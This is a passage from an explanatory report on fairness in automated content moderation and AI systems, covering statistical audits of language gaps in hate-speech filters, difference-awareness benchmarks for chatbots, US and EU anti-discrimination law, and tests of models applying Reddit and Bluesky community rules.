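Comparing a system's best and worst languages tends to exaggerate inequality. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments in each of ten languages, and an auditor tests 100 harmless comments per language. By chance, some samples will contain more than ten mistakes and others fewer, so the best and worst languages will appear to differ. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, the average gap between them was 9.2 percentage points, even though the filter's true error rate was the same in every language.

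A standard formula explains the size of the gap. If the true error rate is p and the auditor tests n cases, the measured rate typically varies by

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If the true error rate is 10% in every language and each language is tested on 100 comments, the standard error of each measured rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100), or 3 percentage points. Across ten languages, the highest and lowest measured rates differ on average by about 3.1 standard errors, or 9.2 points. The expected gap is 3.4 points with two languages and 11.1 with twenty. Testing four times as many comments per language halves the expected gap.

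Auditors often estimate a margin of error by repeatedly resampling their data, but this works badly for the gap between the best and worst languages. The gap can't be negative, so chance differences always push it upwards. In the simulations, intervals meant to contain the true gap 95% of the time never contained it when it was zero, and contained it only 64% to 76% of the time when it was ten points.

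Sabadin and colleagues instead shuffled the results among languages thousands of times, to see how large a gap would appear if language made no difference. Many test cases were variations on the same sentence, so the researchers kept these together when they shuffled. The table compares some of the gaps they observed, in percentage points, with those expected by chance.

| System | Type of error | Observed gap | Expected by chance |
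|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Harmless cases flagged | 52.7 | 8.5 |
| Large Qwen3Guard | Harmless cases flagged | 11.2 | 11.6 |
| Large Qwen3Guard | Hateful cases missed | 68.6 | 23.5 |
| PolyGuard | Harmless cases flagged | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| PolyGuard | Hateful cases missed | 39.3 | 12.7 |

The two larger guard models clearly protect some languages less than others, but their differences in over-flagging are no larger than chance would produce. This weakens one of the paper's main claims, that PolyGuard both over-flags and under-protects Arabic the most. PolyGuard did flag harmless cases most often in Arabic (69%), but the shuffling test doesn't rule out chance as the explanation, and PolyGuard missed far more hate in Hindi than in Arabic.

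An auditor needs about 200 cases per language for each type of error to have an 80% chance of detecting that one language has a 20% error rate when the others have 10%. Detecting a five-point difference takes about 800 cases per language.

### Audits of commercial filters and of Twitter

Unlike Sabadin and colleagues, Hartmann and colleagues tested commercial services. In 2024 they sent about five million queries to filters from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. Error rates depended heavily on the kind of text. On a partly machine-written dataset in which most of the hate is indirect, Jigsaw's Perspective wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and missed 75% of hateful ones. On short posts with more explicit hate, it wrongly flagged 42% and missed 21%. Amazon's filter wrongly flagged 7% and missed 52% on the first dataset, and wrongly flagged 44% and missed 20% on the second. A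 vendor could therefore make the same product look too strict or too lenient by choosing the test.

The researchers also replaced words for minorities with words for the corresponding majority, leaving the rest of each sentence unchanged. Most minority terms produced higher hate scores, and the effect was strongest for terms for LGBTQIA+ people. This is better evidence of bias than a gap in error rates because it doesn't depend on the dataset's labels or on whether one group's texts include more borderline cases. However, the test measures how particular words change the scores, and the audit did not compare languages. It also could not show which thresholds websites use or what they do with the scores.

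Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) studied actual enforcement in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, using a representative sample of 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. Trained native speakers labelled the tweets, which were in eight languages, using Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and the researchers found no link between a tweet's language and its chance of removal. Only about 0.3% of tweets were hateful, so the researchers could have detected only large differences between languages. Still, a filter that works badly in one language may make little difference to users if the platform removes little hateful content in any language.

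Tonneau and colleagues found large differences between languages in how much exposure to hate Twitter could have prevented. The classifiers they tested performed particularly poorly in non-European languages. They simulated a system in which the best available classifier for each language ranked tweets and moderators reviewed the highest-ranked ones first. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, this system substantially reduced exposure to hate in English, French and German but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese effectively unmoderated. About 1,000 moderators could prevent most exposure in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many. The differences came from tweet volume and staff allocation as well as the classifiers, so better classifiers alone might not remove them.

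### Arabic posts that Facebook removed

During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, many Arab users accused Facebook of censoring support for Palestinians. For *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) collected 448 Arabic posts that users submitted after Facebook had removed them. Ten Arab annotators judged each post, first by Facebook's rules and then by their own opinion. They did not know that the posts came from Facebook or that it had removed them.

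Annotators found no violation of Facebook's rules in 59% of their judgements, but in their own opinion they opposed removal in 71%. The 12-point difference comes from cases in which they thought a post broke a rule but should stay up anyway. Most of the disagreement with Facebook was therefore about what its rules prohibit, not whether those rules were right.

The annotators mostly agreed with Facebook about hate speech, including hatred of Jews, but disagreed with it about posts supporting Palestinians and armed Palestinian groups. One removed post was a prayer for Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. Facebook's rules forbid support or praise for people involved in terrorism. Magdy and colleagues suggest that the company may have taken the prayer as support, while the annotators saw it as ordinary decency towards the dead. Facebook may have misapplied the rule, the annotators may have misunderstood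 it, or the rule may be ambiguous.

The 59% figure doesn't measure the error rate of Facebook's Arabic moderation. Magdy and colleagues recruited participants through one researcher's Facebook account, and 93% of them considered Facebook highly biased. People may also be more likely to submit removals that they resent. No non-Arab annotators judged the same posts, so the study can't show whether Arabs disagree with Facebook more than other users do. Human moderators, rather than software, could have removed the posts. Even a representative sample of removed posts wouldn't show how much hate a platform left up.

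Platforms have better records of their own mistakes. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) notes that when a platform reverses a removal on the original evidence, it has in effect admitted an error. The number of successful appeals is therefore a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. In the Facebook sample, only 16 users (3.6%) had won an appeal. The true share of wrongful removals could be far higher, because a third of users had not appealed and Facebook had refused or ignored most of those who did. If a platform published successful appeals by language, outsiders could compare these minimums. But few successful appeals in a language could mean that the platform made few mistakes, that few speakers know how to appeal, or that reviewers judge posts in that language no better than the filter does.

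### Why some languages get worse filters

More training data would solve only part of the problem, according to the 22 specialists whom Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed for *Think Outside the Data*. Most worked on Tamil, Swahili, North African Arabic, or Quechua, an indigenous language of South America. Some worked at universities or start-ups, and others at companies such as Meta and TikTok.

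One difficulty is that the language people use to express hate changes. A Swahili researcher said that people used the word for "spots" to spread hatred around the time of Kenya's 2007–08 election, but by 2022 had switched to lines from a popular song. Academics struggle to follow such changes because platforms have restricted their access to posts. TikTok, for example, gives research access only to people in the United States and Europe.

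Companies also assign the wrong people to label posts. One interviewee's company had asked Kenyan moderators to label posts in Swahili dialects they did not understand. Efforts to match posts with suitable moderators often fail because software can't reliably identify the language. A former Meta employee said the company's safety team prioritized the United States because most of its revenue came from Western markets.

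Other errors come from tools designed with English in mind. Many systems reduce words to their roots before analysing them, which is much harder in Tamil, where one root can have thousands of forms. A Tamil researcher described software that reduced a word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, to a root meaning "sprout", so the filter missed it. Tools can also miss insults where norms differ. Americans may call a friend "dawg", but a Swahili researcher said that the word is disrespectful in Kenya when used for a person, and that Perspective missed such insults.

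The interviews identify possible causes but can't show how much each contributes, and several of these examples come from one person. Researchers also reported that tools for collecting posts often mistake text for English if it mixes languages or uses Latin letters for a language with its own script. Such mistakes could leave developers with less romanised Hindi to train on. This might help explain why the larger guard models improved so little on romanised Hindi, but Sabadin and colleagues did not test that explanation.

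## Should the standard of fairness change with the setting?

A filter that misses most hate speech written in Hindi is unfair to Hindi speakers by almost any standard. In many other cases, whether a system is fair depends on the standard used, and a standard that suits loans may not suit prison sentences or medical care.

A developer has to choose a definition of fairness and, separately, decide whether the system may treat groups differently. For example, a bank could define fairness as equal false positive rates across groups and use that definition for all its products, but it might still need a different cut-off for each group to make the rates equal.

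### The case for one standard

If every system followed the same published rule, people would know what to expect from all of them. Companies also couldn't give in to the temptation to pick whichever definition made a product look best. The choice of definition can change the result, as it did for COMPAS, which looked fair by the test its defenders chose but unfair by the one its critics chose.

The most popular candidate for a single rule is identical treatment, under which a decision should stay the same if only the person's group changes. Its supporters see it as the best protection against prejudice, because people have often used supposed differences between groups to justify excluding women and minorities. President Donald Trump appealed to this principle in an April 2025 executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which favours a "colorblind society" and describes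 people as "individuals, not components of a particular race or group."

Identical treatment is also easy to audit. A tester asks a chatbot whether a bank should lend to a particular applicant, then changes the applicant's race and asks again. If the answer changes, the chatbot fails. The tester doesn't need to know anything about lending or the history of discrimination. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that this convenience is one reason researchers have relied too much on such tests.

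### Why different goods may need different rules

The best-known philosophical case for several standards is Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983). Walzer argued that the right way to distribute something depends on what it means to the people who share it. Medical care should go to people who need it, prizes to people who deserve them, and ordinary goods to people willing to pay for them. Injustice arises, he thought, when people use success in one area to gain advantages in another, for example when rich people buy political office.

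The American tool that chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs fits Walzer's description, although he wrote long before it existed. The programme was meant for those in greatest need, but the tool selected patients based on past spending.

Reuben Binns brought such arguments to computer scientists in *Fairness in Machine Learning: Lessons from Political Philosophy* (2018). Philosophers disagree about what makes discrimination wrong and what a society should try to equalise. Luck egalitarians, for example, object to inequalities caused by circumstances people did not choose. They could accept a higher car insurance premium for a driver who chooses to speed, but not a higher health insurance premium for someone born with a heart defect. Binns used Walzer's spheres to suggest that a measure of fairness may be right for one kind of decision and wrong for another.

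Walzer's theory works best where people agree about what a good is for. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in a 1983 review that they often don't. Americans, for instance, disagree about how much medical care should depend on ability to pay. So knowing that a system allocates medical care is not enough to determine which standard it should meet.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness*, traced some of the disagreement over definitions of fairness to assumptions about data. They distinguished the quality a decision-maker cares about, such as an applicant's ability, from what the decision-maker can observe, such as a test score. Suppose 40% of group A and 20% of group B pass an admissions test. Someone who believes that scores reflect ability will admit everyone who passes. Someone who believes that the groups are equally able will attribute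 the gap to the test and admit the same share of each group. Each will consider the other's method unfair, and they can't settle who is right from the scores alone.

A practical reason for the standard to vary is that some data measure the outcome of interest more directly than others. Loan repayment records show quite directly whether borrowers repay, while arrest records also reflect where the police patrol. Someone could reasonably trust the repayment data and correct the arrest data for bias.

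### Moving a fairness tool to another setting

Software developers like to write reusable code. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) warned that this habit is dangerous for fairness tools, and called the danger the "portability trap". A tool contains assumptions about its original setting, and someone who reuses it elsewhere may not notice that those assumptions no longer hold. Equal opportunity, for example, protects loan applicants who would repay, but in a comment filter it does not protect people whose harmless comments the filter removes.

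Moving a tool to another country can cause more problems. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers, activists and other experts on India. Tools built around American racial categories leave out caste, which shapes access to jobs and housing in India and can be revealed by a surname. Many women share a phone with their family, so a system designed for one user per phone will misread their behaviour, and people without internet access may not appear in the data at all. Fairness researchers also tend to assume that people harmed by a system can complain to a regulator, go to court or interest a journalist, which is harder for many Indians.

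The remedies differ as well. India's constitution allows governments to reserve university places and public jobs for disadvantaged castes. A hiring tool that set aside places by group could therefore carry out an accepted policy in India but would probably be illegal in the United States.

These arguments make it hard to defend a single definition of fairness for every setting, but much of the case for fixed rules still holds. A hospital and a bank can use different rules and still be predictable if each publishes its rule before anyone uses its system. Auditors can then test each system against its own rule. The worry about prejudice is harder to answer, because someone still has to decide which group differences matter in each setting and may decide badly.

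### Testing whether a model recognises relevant differences

Chatbots sometimes treat groups identically when the facts about them differ. Wang and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude gave the same military fitness requirements for men and women, and that Google's Gemini suggested the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of China's last emperor. They use "difference awareness" to mean a model's ability to treat groups differently where the facts or a stated value justify it.

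The usual tests could not have caught such mistakes. The researchers reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded identical treatment. More than half also did not specify whether a model should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be. For example, if a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as" with different jobs, it may be repeating a stereotype or reflecting employment statistics.

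The researchers therefore wrote four benchmarks about facts and four about values. The table gives an example from each.

| Benchmark | Kind | What the model has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Factual | Whether Togo or Sierra Leone had a higher share of Christians in 2010 |
| Occupation | Factual | Whether Black or white people were overrepresented among social service assistants in 2020 |
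| Law | Factual | Whether a synagogue hiring a director may consider only Reform Jews |
| Asylum | Factual | Whether Mexican Catholics or Protestants had a better case for asylum in 2014 |
| Assumptions | Value-based | Whether it is worse to assume that a man in a wheelchair did not understand a discussion than to assume it of a man with a briefcase |
| Statements | Value-based | Whether a joke about needing loans to buy food is worse when it is about Africans than about Europeans |
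| Affirmative action | Value-based | Whether employers should try harder to recruit Black or white management analysts |
| Cultural appropriation | Value-based | Whether a white American or a Lakota should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party |

Each benchmark has 1,000 questions where the answer key recognises a difference between two groups and 1,000 where it does not. Every question offers a choice between the first group, the second group and "no difference". Suppose a model gives these answers:

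| | Right group | Wrong group | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions with a difference | 600 | 100 | 300 |
| 1,000 questions without one | – | 200 | 800 |

The first measure, DiffAware, is the share of questions with a difference that the model answers correctly:

DiffAware = 600 ÷ (600 + 100 + 300) = 0.60

The second, CtxtAware, shows whether the model picks out a group only when it should. It divides the same 600 correct answers by themselves plus the 200 cases in which the model saw a difference that was not there:

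CtxtAware = 600 ÷ (600 + 200) = 0.75

Random guessing scores about a third on both DiffAware and CtxtAware. A model that always answered "no difference" would score 0 on DiffAware, though it could get a perfect score on a benchmark that rewards identical treatment. A model that always picked a group, even when there was no difference, and picked the right one whenever there was, would score 1 on DiffAware and 0.5 on CtxtAware.

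In late 2024 Wang and colleagues tested ten language models. The two that did best on popular fairness benchmarks, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on those but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures, DiffAware and CtxtAware. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but no better DiffAware scores. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current chatbots, but the older benchmarks would still not detect the same problem in a new model.

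### When debiasing backfires

Developers sometimes try to make a model fairer by adding an instruction such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased". Wang and colleagues tested four published instructions of this kind on three of the larger models. DiffAware fell in nearly every case, and most on the value-based questions. On the factual questions, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would switch to answering that neither sex was. Asylum questions were the exception, perhaps because the instruction made the models more likely to accept one group's claim instead of rejecting both.

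A model's DiffAware score can fall without the model getting worse. Suppose an instruction makes the model in the example more cautious, so that it gives 350 correct answers instead of 600 and reports 100 false differences instead of 200. DiffAware falls to 0.35, but CtxtAware rises slightly to 0.78. Whether that is an improvement depends on which does more harm, missing a real difference or reporting a false one. But dropping a correct fact to make an answer seem fair benefits nobody.

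The researchers found that asking models to pay more attention to group differences could raise DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware. They doubt that any single instruction will enable a model to recognize when a difference matters.

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues replied in October 2026 that models may have this awareness but not use it. A model has to work out whether a group difference is relevant and then what follows from it. The researchers suggest that when a model has to do both at once, it falls back on the easier rule of treating everyone the same. Psychologists have described people making the same kind of substitution when a question is hard.

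Their remedy is to have the model first decide whether the situation calls for equal treatment or for recognising a difference, then answer the original question in light of that decision. The researchers compared this two-step method with four others on ten models and the four value-based benchmarks. It had the highest DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 comparisons, although one rival method had the advantage of showing the model a pair of examples from the same benchmark.

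In almost every comparison, the two-step method beat another rival that gave models definitions of both principles without separating the steps. This suggests the two-step method did more than hint that groups can differ, and it supports the shortcut explanation. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues also supports that explanation. They found artificial neurons linked to each principle, and those linked to equal treatment were more active when models answered in one step.

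The researchers also found that correcting a model's answer to the first question did not always improve its final answer and sometimes made it worse. If the only difficulty were doing two things at once, supplying the right answer to one of them should have helped. DiffAware also rises whenever a model picks out the right group more often, for whatever reason, so the 28 wins alone can't show that the models became better at telling when a difference matters.

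Both papers also rely on answer keys that many readers would dispute. On the affirmative action benchmark, the answer marked correct is to make a greater effort to recruit groups underrepresented in an occupation. Someone who shares the view in Trump's executive order would answer "no additional effort" every time and score 0 on DiffAware. Wang and colleagues accept that people may prefer other values, and advise users to choose the benchmarks that suit their purpose instead of averaging all eight. Zhang and colleagues left out the factual benchmarks because a model might fail them through ignorance, so all 40 of their comparisons measure agreement with a particular set of values. Factual keys can also go out of date, and the one about law reflects American law at the end of 2024.

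### What American law allows

*What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) defines two kinds of discrimination that American law recognises. Disparate treatment is intentional harm based on a characteristic such as race or sex. *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration* (UNC School of Government, 2025) gives the example of an employer who rejects a woman because he doesn't like having women in the workplace. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral policy does disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group, regardless of intent. The Constitution forbids only intentional discrimination, so claims of disparate impact depend on particular statutes and regulations.

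The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. Federal guidelines from 1978 give employers a rough test called the four-fifths rule. If a screening tool passes 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the second rate is 70% of the first, which is below the 80% threshold and counts as evidence of adverse impact. The employer can still defend the tool by showing that it measures something the job requires. The law therefore compares pass rates, as demographic parity does, but does not require them to be equal.

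Designing a tool to avoid one kind of discrimination can lead to claims of the other. If the tool uses one cut-off for everyone, the employer may face a claim of disparate impact, but if it uses a lower cut-off for Black applicants, a white applicant can claim disparate treatment. This conflict is central to Trump's objection that disparate-impact liability "all but requires" businesses to consider race and balance their numbers. The Department of Justice (2025) adds that organisations have to pay for statistical analysis to find unintended disparities, and then feel pressure to remove them by treating racial groups differently.

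In *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights defends the doctrine because it lets victims challenge an unfair AI system without proving what its creators intended. Liability for results also gives developers a reason to test their systems and fix the training data or model, which can help employers find qualified people they would otherwise miss.

The strength of the government's objection depends on how a developer would reduce the disparity. The objection is strong against separate cut-offs, because they treat individuals differently by race. It is weak against training a health tool to predict illness instead of cost, which does not treat individuals differently by race and makes the tool work better. Choosing the least unequal of several equally accurate models falls in between, because the developer considers race when comparing the models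 but the chosen model applies the same rule to everyone.

### What followed the executive order

A president can't repeal a statute, so Trump ordered federal agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority and begin removing disparate impact from their regulations. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025). In December the Department of Justice removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funds. The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact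 rule* (2026) reported one by the Education Department in July.

Lending rules also changed in April 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decided to stop using disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The National Urban League (a civil rights organisation) and an association of community developers sued the bureau in October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

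In June 2026 the Justice Department told the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. According to the department's press release, *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, employers need to show only that a hiring test is reasonable or useful, or that it serves a valid business purpose. People who challenge a test must prove that it caused the disparity and propose an alternative that works as well and produces less unequal results. The EEOC has also moved to withdraw the 1978 guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

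Employers and lenders can still face disparate-impact claims. The June opinion did not change the employment statute or stop workers from suing (Zheliabovskii, 2026, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*). New York and New Jersey have written disparate impact into their own laws (Gurrieri, 2026, *Feds, States' Disparate Impact Split Adds Compliance Wrinkle*). In September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Until courts settle such cases, a company that uses the same model nationwide may have to meet one standard in New Jersey and another elsewhere.

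### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination is much harder to justify, even when the difference between groups is real. In the 2011 *Test-Achats* case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums, although statistics showed that their risks differed. A chatbot that based its advice on pricing only on those statistics would therefore recommend an illegal practice to an insurer.

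Legal protection against discrimination depends on the setting. EU-wide rules forbid racial discrimination in employment, education and housing, but they forbid discrimination by religion, age, disability or sexual orientation only in employment. Many member states have laws that go further.

Courts also decide case by case how large a disadvantage has to be and what can justify it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) concluded in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that no fixed statistical test can reproduce these judgements. They proposed that developers report a standard statistic and leave judges to interpret it. Auditors could then use the same measurement in every setting and still reach different verdicts.

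To calculate such a statistic, a developer needs to know which group people belong to, but European privacy law restricts collecting data on ethnicity, religion and health. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for high-risk systems, which include many hiring and credit-scoring tools. Developers of these systems may process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough and if they protect the sensitive data strictly.

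### Which definition do people prefer?

Surveys of the public have found support for several definitions of fairness. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), demographic parity matched people's judgements better than the alternatives. Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked about loans in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* and found that people tended to prefer dividing money in proportion to how likely each applicant was to repay. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024) describes other research in which social workers and people with children slightly preferred equalized odds for predicting child maltreatment.

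*Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (2024) asked members of the public about a tool for placing donated kidneys. Participants cared most about equal accuracy across groups. They gave almost no weight to calibration by age or gender, although calibration within groups is the only criterion that Hedden's coin example does not rule out.

The surveys offered different sets of definitions and explained them differently, so the different answers may not mean that people want a different standard in each setting. Non-experts also find equalized odds hard to understand, which may make them less likely to choose it.

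A survey that asks the same question about several settings gives better evidence. *Statistical Equity* (2020) asked people to choose, in four situations, between equal treatment of groups and a rule that compensates for past disadvantage. People strongly preferred compensation in two but not in the other two.

In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 Americans about automated systems for prison sentencing, health insurance, mortgages and hiring. Each person considered one setting, and some had to choose between fairness and other goals, including accuracy, privacy and security against tampering. The privacy risk in the table is that an employee could work out how many women were in the training data.

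| Setting | Fairness before accuracy | Fairness before privacy | Fairness before security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison sentencing | 20% | 73% | 40% |
| Health insurance | 22% | 44% | 45% |
| Mortgages | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Hiring | 32% | 67% | 51% |

The setting clearly affected how people ranked fairness against privacy. It had less effect on how they ranked accuracy, which most people put first in every setting, although the preference was not statistically significant in hiring. *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* had similarly found that people give accuracy more weight than equality when the stakes are high.

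The survey's wording probably made fairness look less attractive than it would in practice, because people who wanted a system with no bias at all had to accept "highly incorrect" results. Real corrections can reduce accuracy much less, as in the four public-policy projects where precision changed by no more than one percentage point. The biased systems in the survey favoured brunettes, and people may care more about bias by race or sex. Bosri and colleagues also found that participants regarded unfair results as a kind of inaccuracy, so some who chose accuracy may have thought they were choosing fairness as well.

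Companies may be tempted to ask AI agents such questions instead of people. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* by repeating, with AI agents, a well-known experiment in which groups of people agreed on how to distribute income before they knew what their own would be. Human and AI groups both favoured the highest total income that still guaranteed a minimum for the worst-off, but the AI groups agreed on this much more often. The agents' judgements also changed with the underlying model and with the language that described their characters.

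## Can one system apply the rules of many communities?

Reddit hosts hundreds of thousands of communities, and volunteers in each write and enforce their own rules. Software that moderated all of them would sometimes have to flag a comment in one community and allow the same comment in another. Developers can train a separate model for each community, tell a single model which community it is judging, or show the model that community's written rules or past decisions. In tests on Reddit data, models have usually done better with past decisions than with written rules alone, but small communities have few decisions to learn from. Chatbots have the further problem of often not knowing whose norms apply.

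### Training on each community's decisions

The most direct design is a separate classifier for each community, trained on what its moderators removed. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) built such classifiers for 97 large Reddit communities, using comments posted in 2016 and 2017. Each classifier was a copy of BERT, a small language model. For comparison, they trained one BERT model on pooled comments from 60 communities, without labels showing which community each came from, and asked ChatGPT to judge comments without any training examples. The F1 score in the table combines precision with recall, the share of removed comments that a model caught.

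| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| BERT, one model per community | 0.81 |
| BERT, one model for all | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT, told the community's name and rules | 0.68 |
| ChatGPT, told only the community's name | 0.70 |
| ChatGPT, told nothing about the community | 0.56 |

The dataset was balanced between removed and unremoved comments, so a filter that flagged everything would score about 0.67. Compared with that baseline, the separate models did well, and ChatGPT did poorly even when it was given the rules. The separate models' lead over the pooled one is harder to interpret, because the pooled model was trained on only 60 of the 97 communities in the test.

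Training a separate model for each community takes a lot of data. These communities had between 2,600 and 248,000 training comments each, with a median of about 18,000, and a new community has none. A company would also have to maintain thousands of models, and each would reproduce the habits of its community's moderators, including any prejudices.

A single model that takes the community as an input needs less data from each community, because examples from one can teach it about others. CREHate did this with country tags, with mixed results, and jury learning does the same for individual annotators. In Kim and colleagues' test, ChatGPT's score rose from 0.56 to 0.70 when it received the community's name, presumably because it had learned about these communities in training. A name helps less when a community's standards are unusual. In r/fantasyfootball, ChatGPT scored 0.32 with the name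 and 0.48 with the name and rules, while the community's own classifier scored 0.82.

### One comment under two rulebooks

A policy-conditioned classifier takes a written rule as input each time it is used, so a community can change its standard by editing the rule. For example, the comment "That haircut looks like you lost a bet" under a photo would probably be acceptable in r/RoastMe, where people post photos of themselves and invite insults, but it could break a rule in r/santamonica, a community about the California city, where members must disagree "gracefully without personal attacks."

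The website looks up where the comment appeared and fetches that community's description and rules. It puts them into a prompt with the comment and the discussion before it, and the model must choose either the rule the comment breaks or "no rules broken". If it applies the rules correctly, the same model will choose "no rules broken" when the comment appears in r/RoastMe and the rule about respect when it appears in r/santamonica. The site then leaves the comment up, removes it or sends it to a moderator.

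Other classifiers check a text against one policy at a time. Google's ShieldGemma takes a text and a policy, compares how likely it is to answer "Yes" and "No" to whether the text violates the policy, and converts the result to a probability. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how such models handle reclaimed slurs, counts anything above 0.5 as a violation. *Asking for It* describes smaller models that take in a community's full rule set, pick the rule that applies, and work on communities that were not in their training data.

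Accuracy alone can't show whether a classifier is using the rules. Suppose 100 joking insults all break r/santamonica's rules and none break r/RoastMe's. A classifier that ignored the rules and flagged every insult would be 50% accurate across the two communities, but it would not judge any insult correctly in both.

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, used a paired test of this kind on four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged the same texts by three criteria: whether the wording was offensive, whether the author favoured harm, and whether the text explained how to do harm. When the correct answers to the second and third criteria differed, the models often gave the same answer to both. They also tended to flag jokes and quotations for their wording, although the first criterion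 exempted most of these. On one set of online comments, Gemini was 92% accurate in judging whether the author favoured harm, but it caught only 25% of the comments whose authors did. These rates are approximate because the correct answers came from another language model's scores, though people who checked a sample largely agreed with those scores.

### Results on Reddit and Bluesky

Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *PluRule*, tested models on the rules of 1,989 Reddit communities. They collected 13,371 pairs of comments in nine languages, with both comments in each pair taken from the same discussion. A moderator had publicly told the author of one comment which rule they had broken, and no moderator had replied to the other comment. The models had to judge each comment separately and either name the broken rule or answer "no rules broken".

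The best model, GPT-5.2, was right 57.7% of the time. A program that always answered "no rules broken" would be right 50% of the time, so Kachwala and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 barely beat a trivial baseline. That is a little harsh, since the trivial program never catches a violation. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) breaks down GPT-5.2's results on a version of the test that showed it the comment and rules but not the discussion. The model named the right rule for 41% of the violations, far more than it would have by guessing among a community's rules. But it also wrongly flagged 31% of the compliant comments, so no website could safely let it remove comments by itself.

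Some of the errors matter less than the score suggests. One Santa Monica user accused another of working for a businessman and then insulted the businessman. GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respect, but the moderator had cited a rule against calling people paid shills. The benchmark counts this as a mistake, although either answer would have brought the comment to a moderator's attention. The labels are also imperfect. A moderator who didn't reply to a comment may never have read it, and the researchers matched decisions made up to 2023 with rules collected in November 2025.

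GPT-5.2 did relatively well on civility (69%) and self-promotion (63%), which many communities have rules about. It did worse on relevance (44%), low-effort comments (43%) and location (30%), where the rules are more specific to each community.

Newer models have done better than an existing moderation system on another platform, the social network Bluesky. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave several models Bluesky's written policy and tested them on 1,000 random posts.

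| System | Harmful posts caught | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 67% | 55% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (open model) | 67% | 42% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 58% | 31% | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 12% | 100% | 0.22 |

The researchers judged only about 27 of the posts (2.7%) harmful. Gemini therefore caught about 18 harmful posts and wrongly flagged about 15 others, while Bluesky's system caught about three and wrongly flagged none. With so few harmful posts, the ranking of the models could easily change in a larger sample. The test also covers only one platform's policy, so it can't show whether these models would switch correctly between different communities' rules.

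When the researchers added detailed rules about what each label covers and which exceptions apply, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and their F1 scores rose by up to 25%. Bluesky's full policy is about 3,000 words long, whereas Reddit communities often write only a sentence or two per rule, which may partly explain why models do worse on Reddit.

A model trained for safety isn't necessarily better at following someone else's policy. Llama Guard, which Meta trained to screen chatbot conversations, scored 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it came from. It still scored lower than the general model when given Bluesky's full policy.

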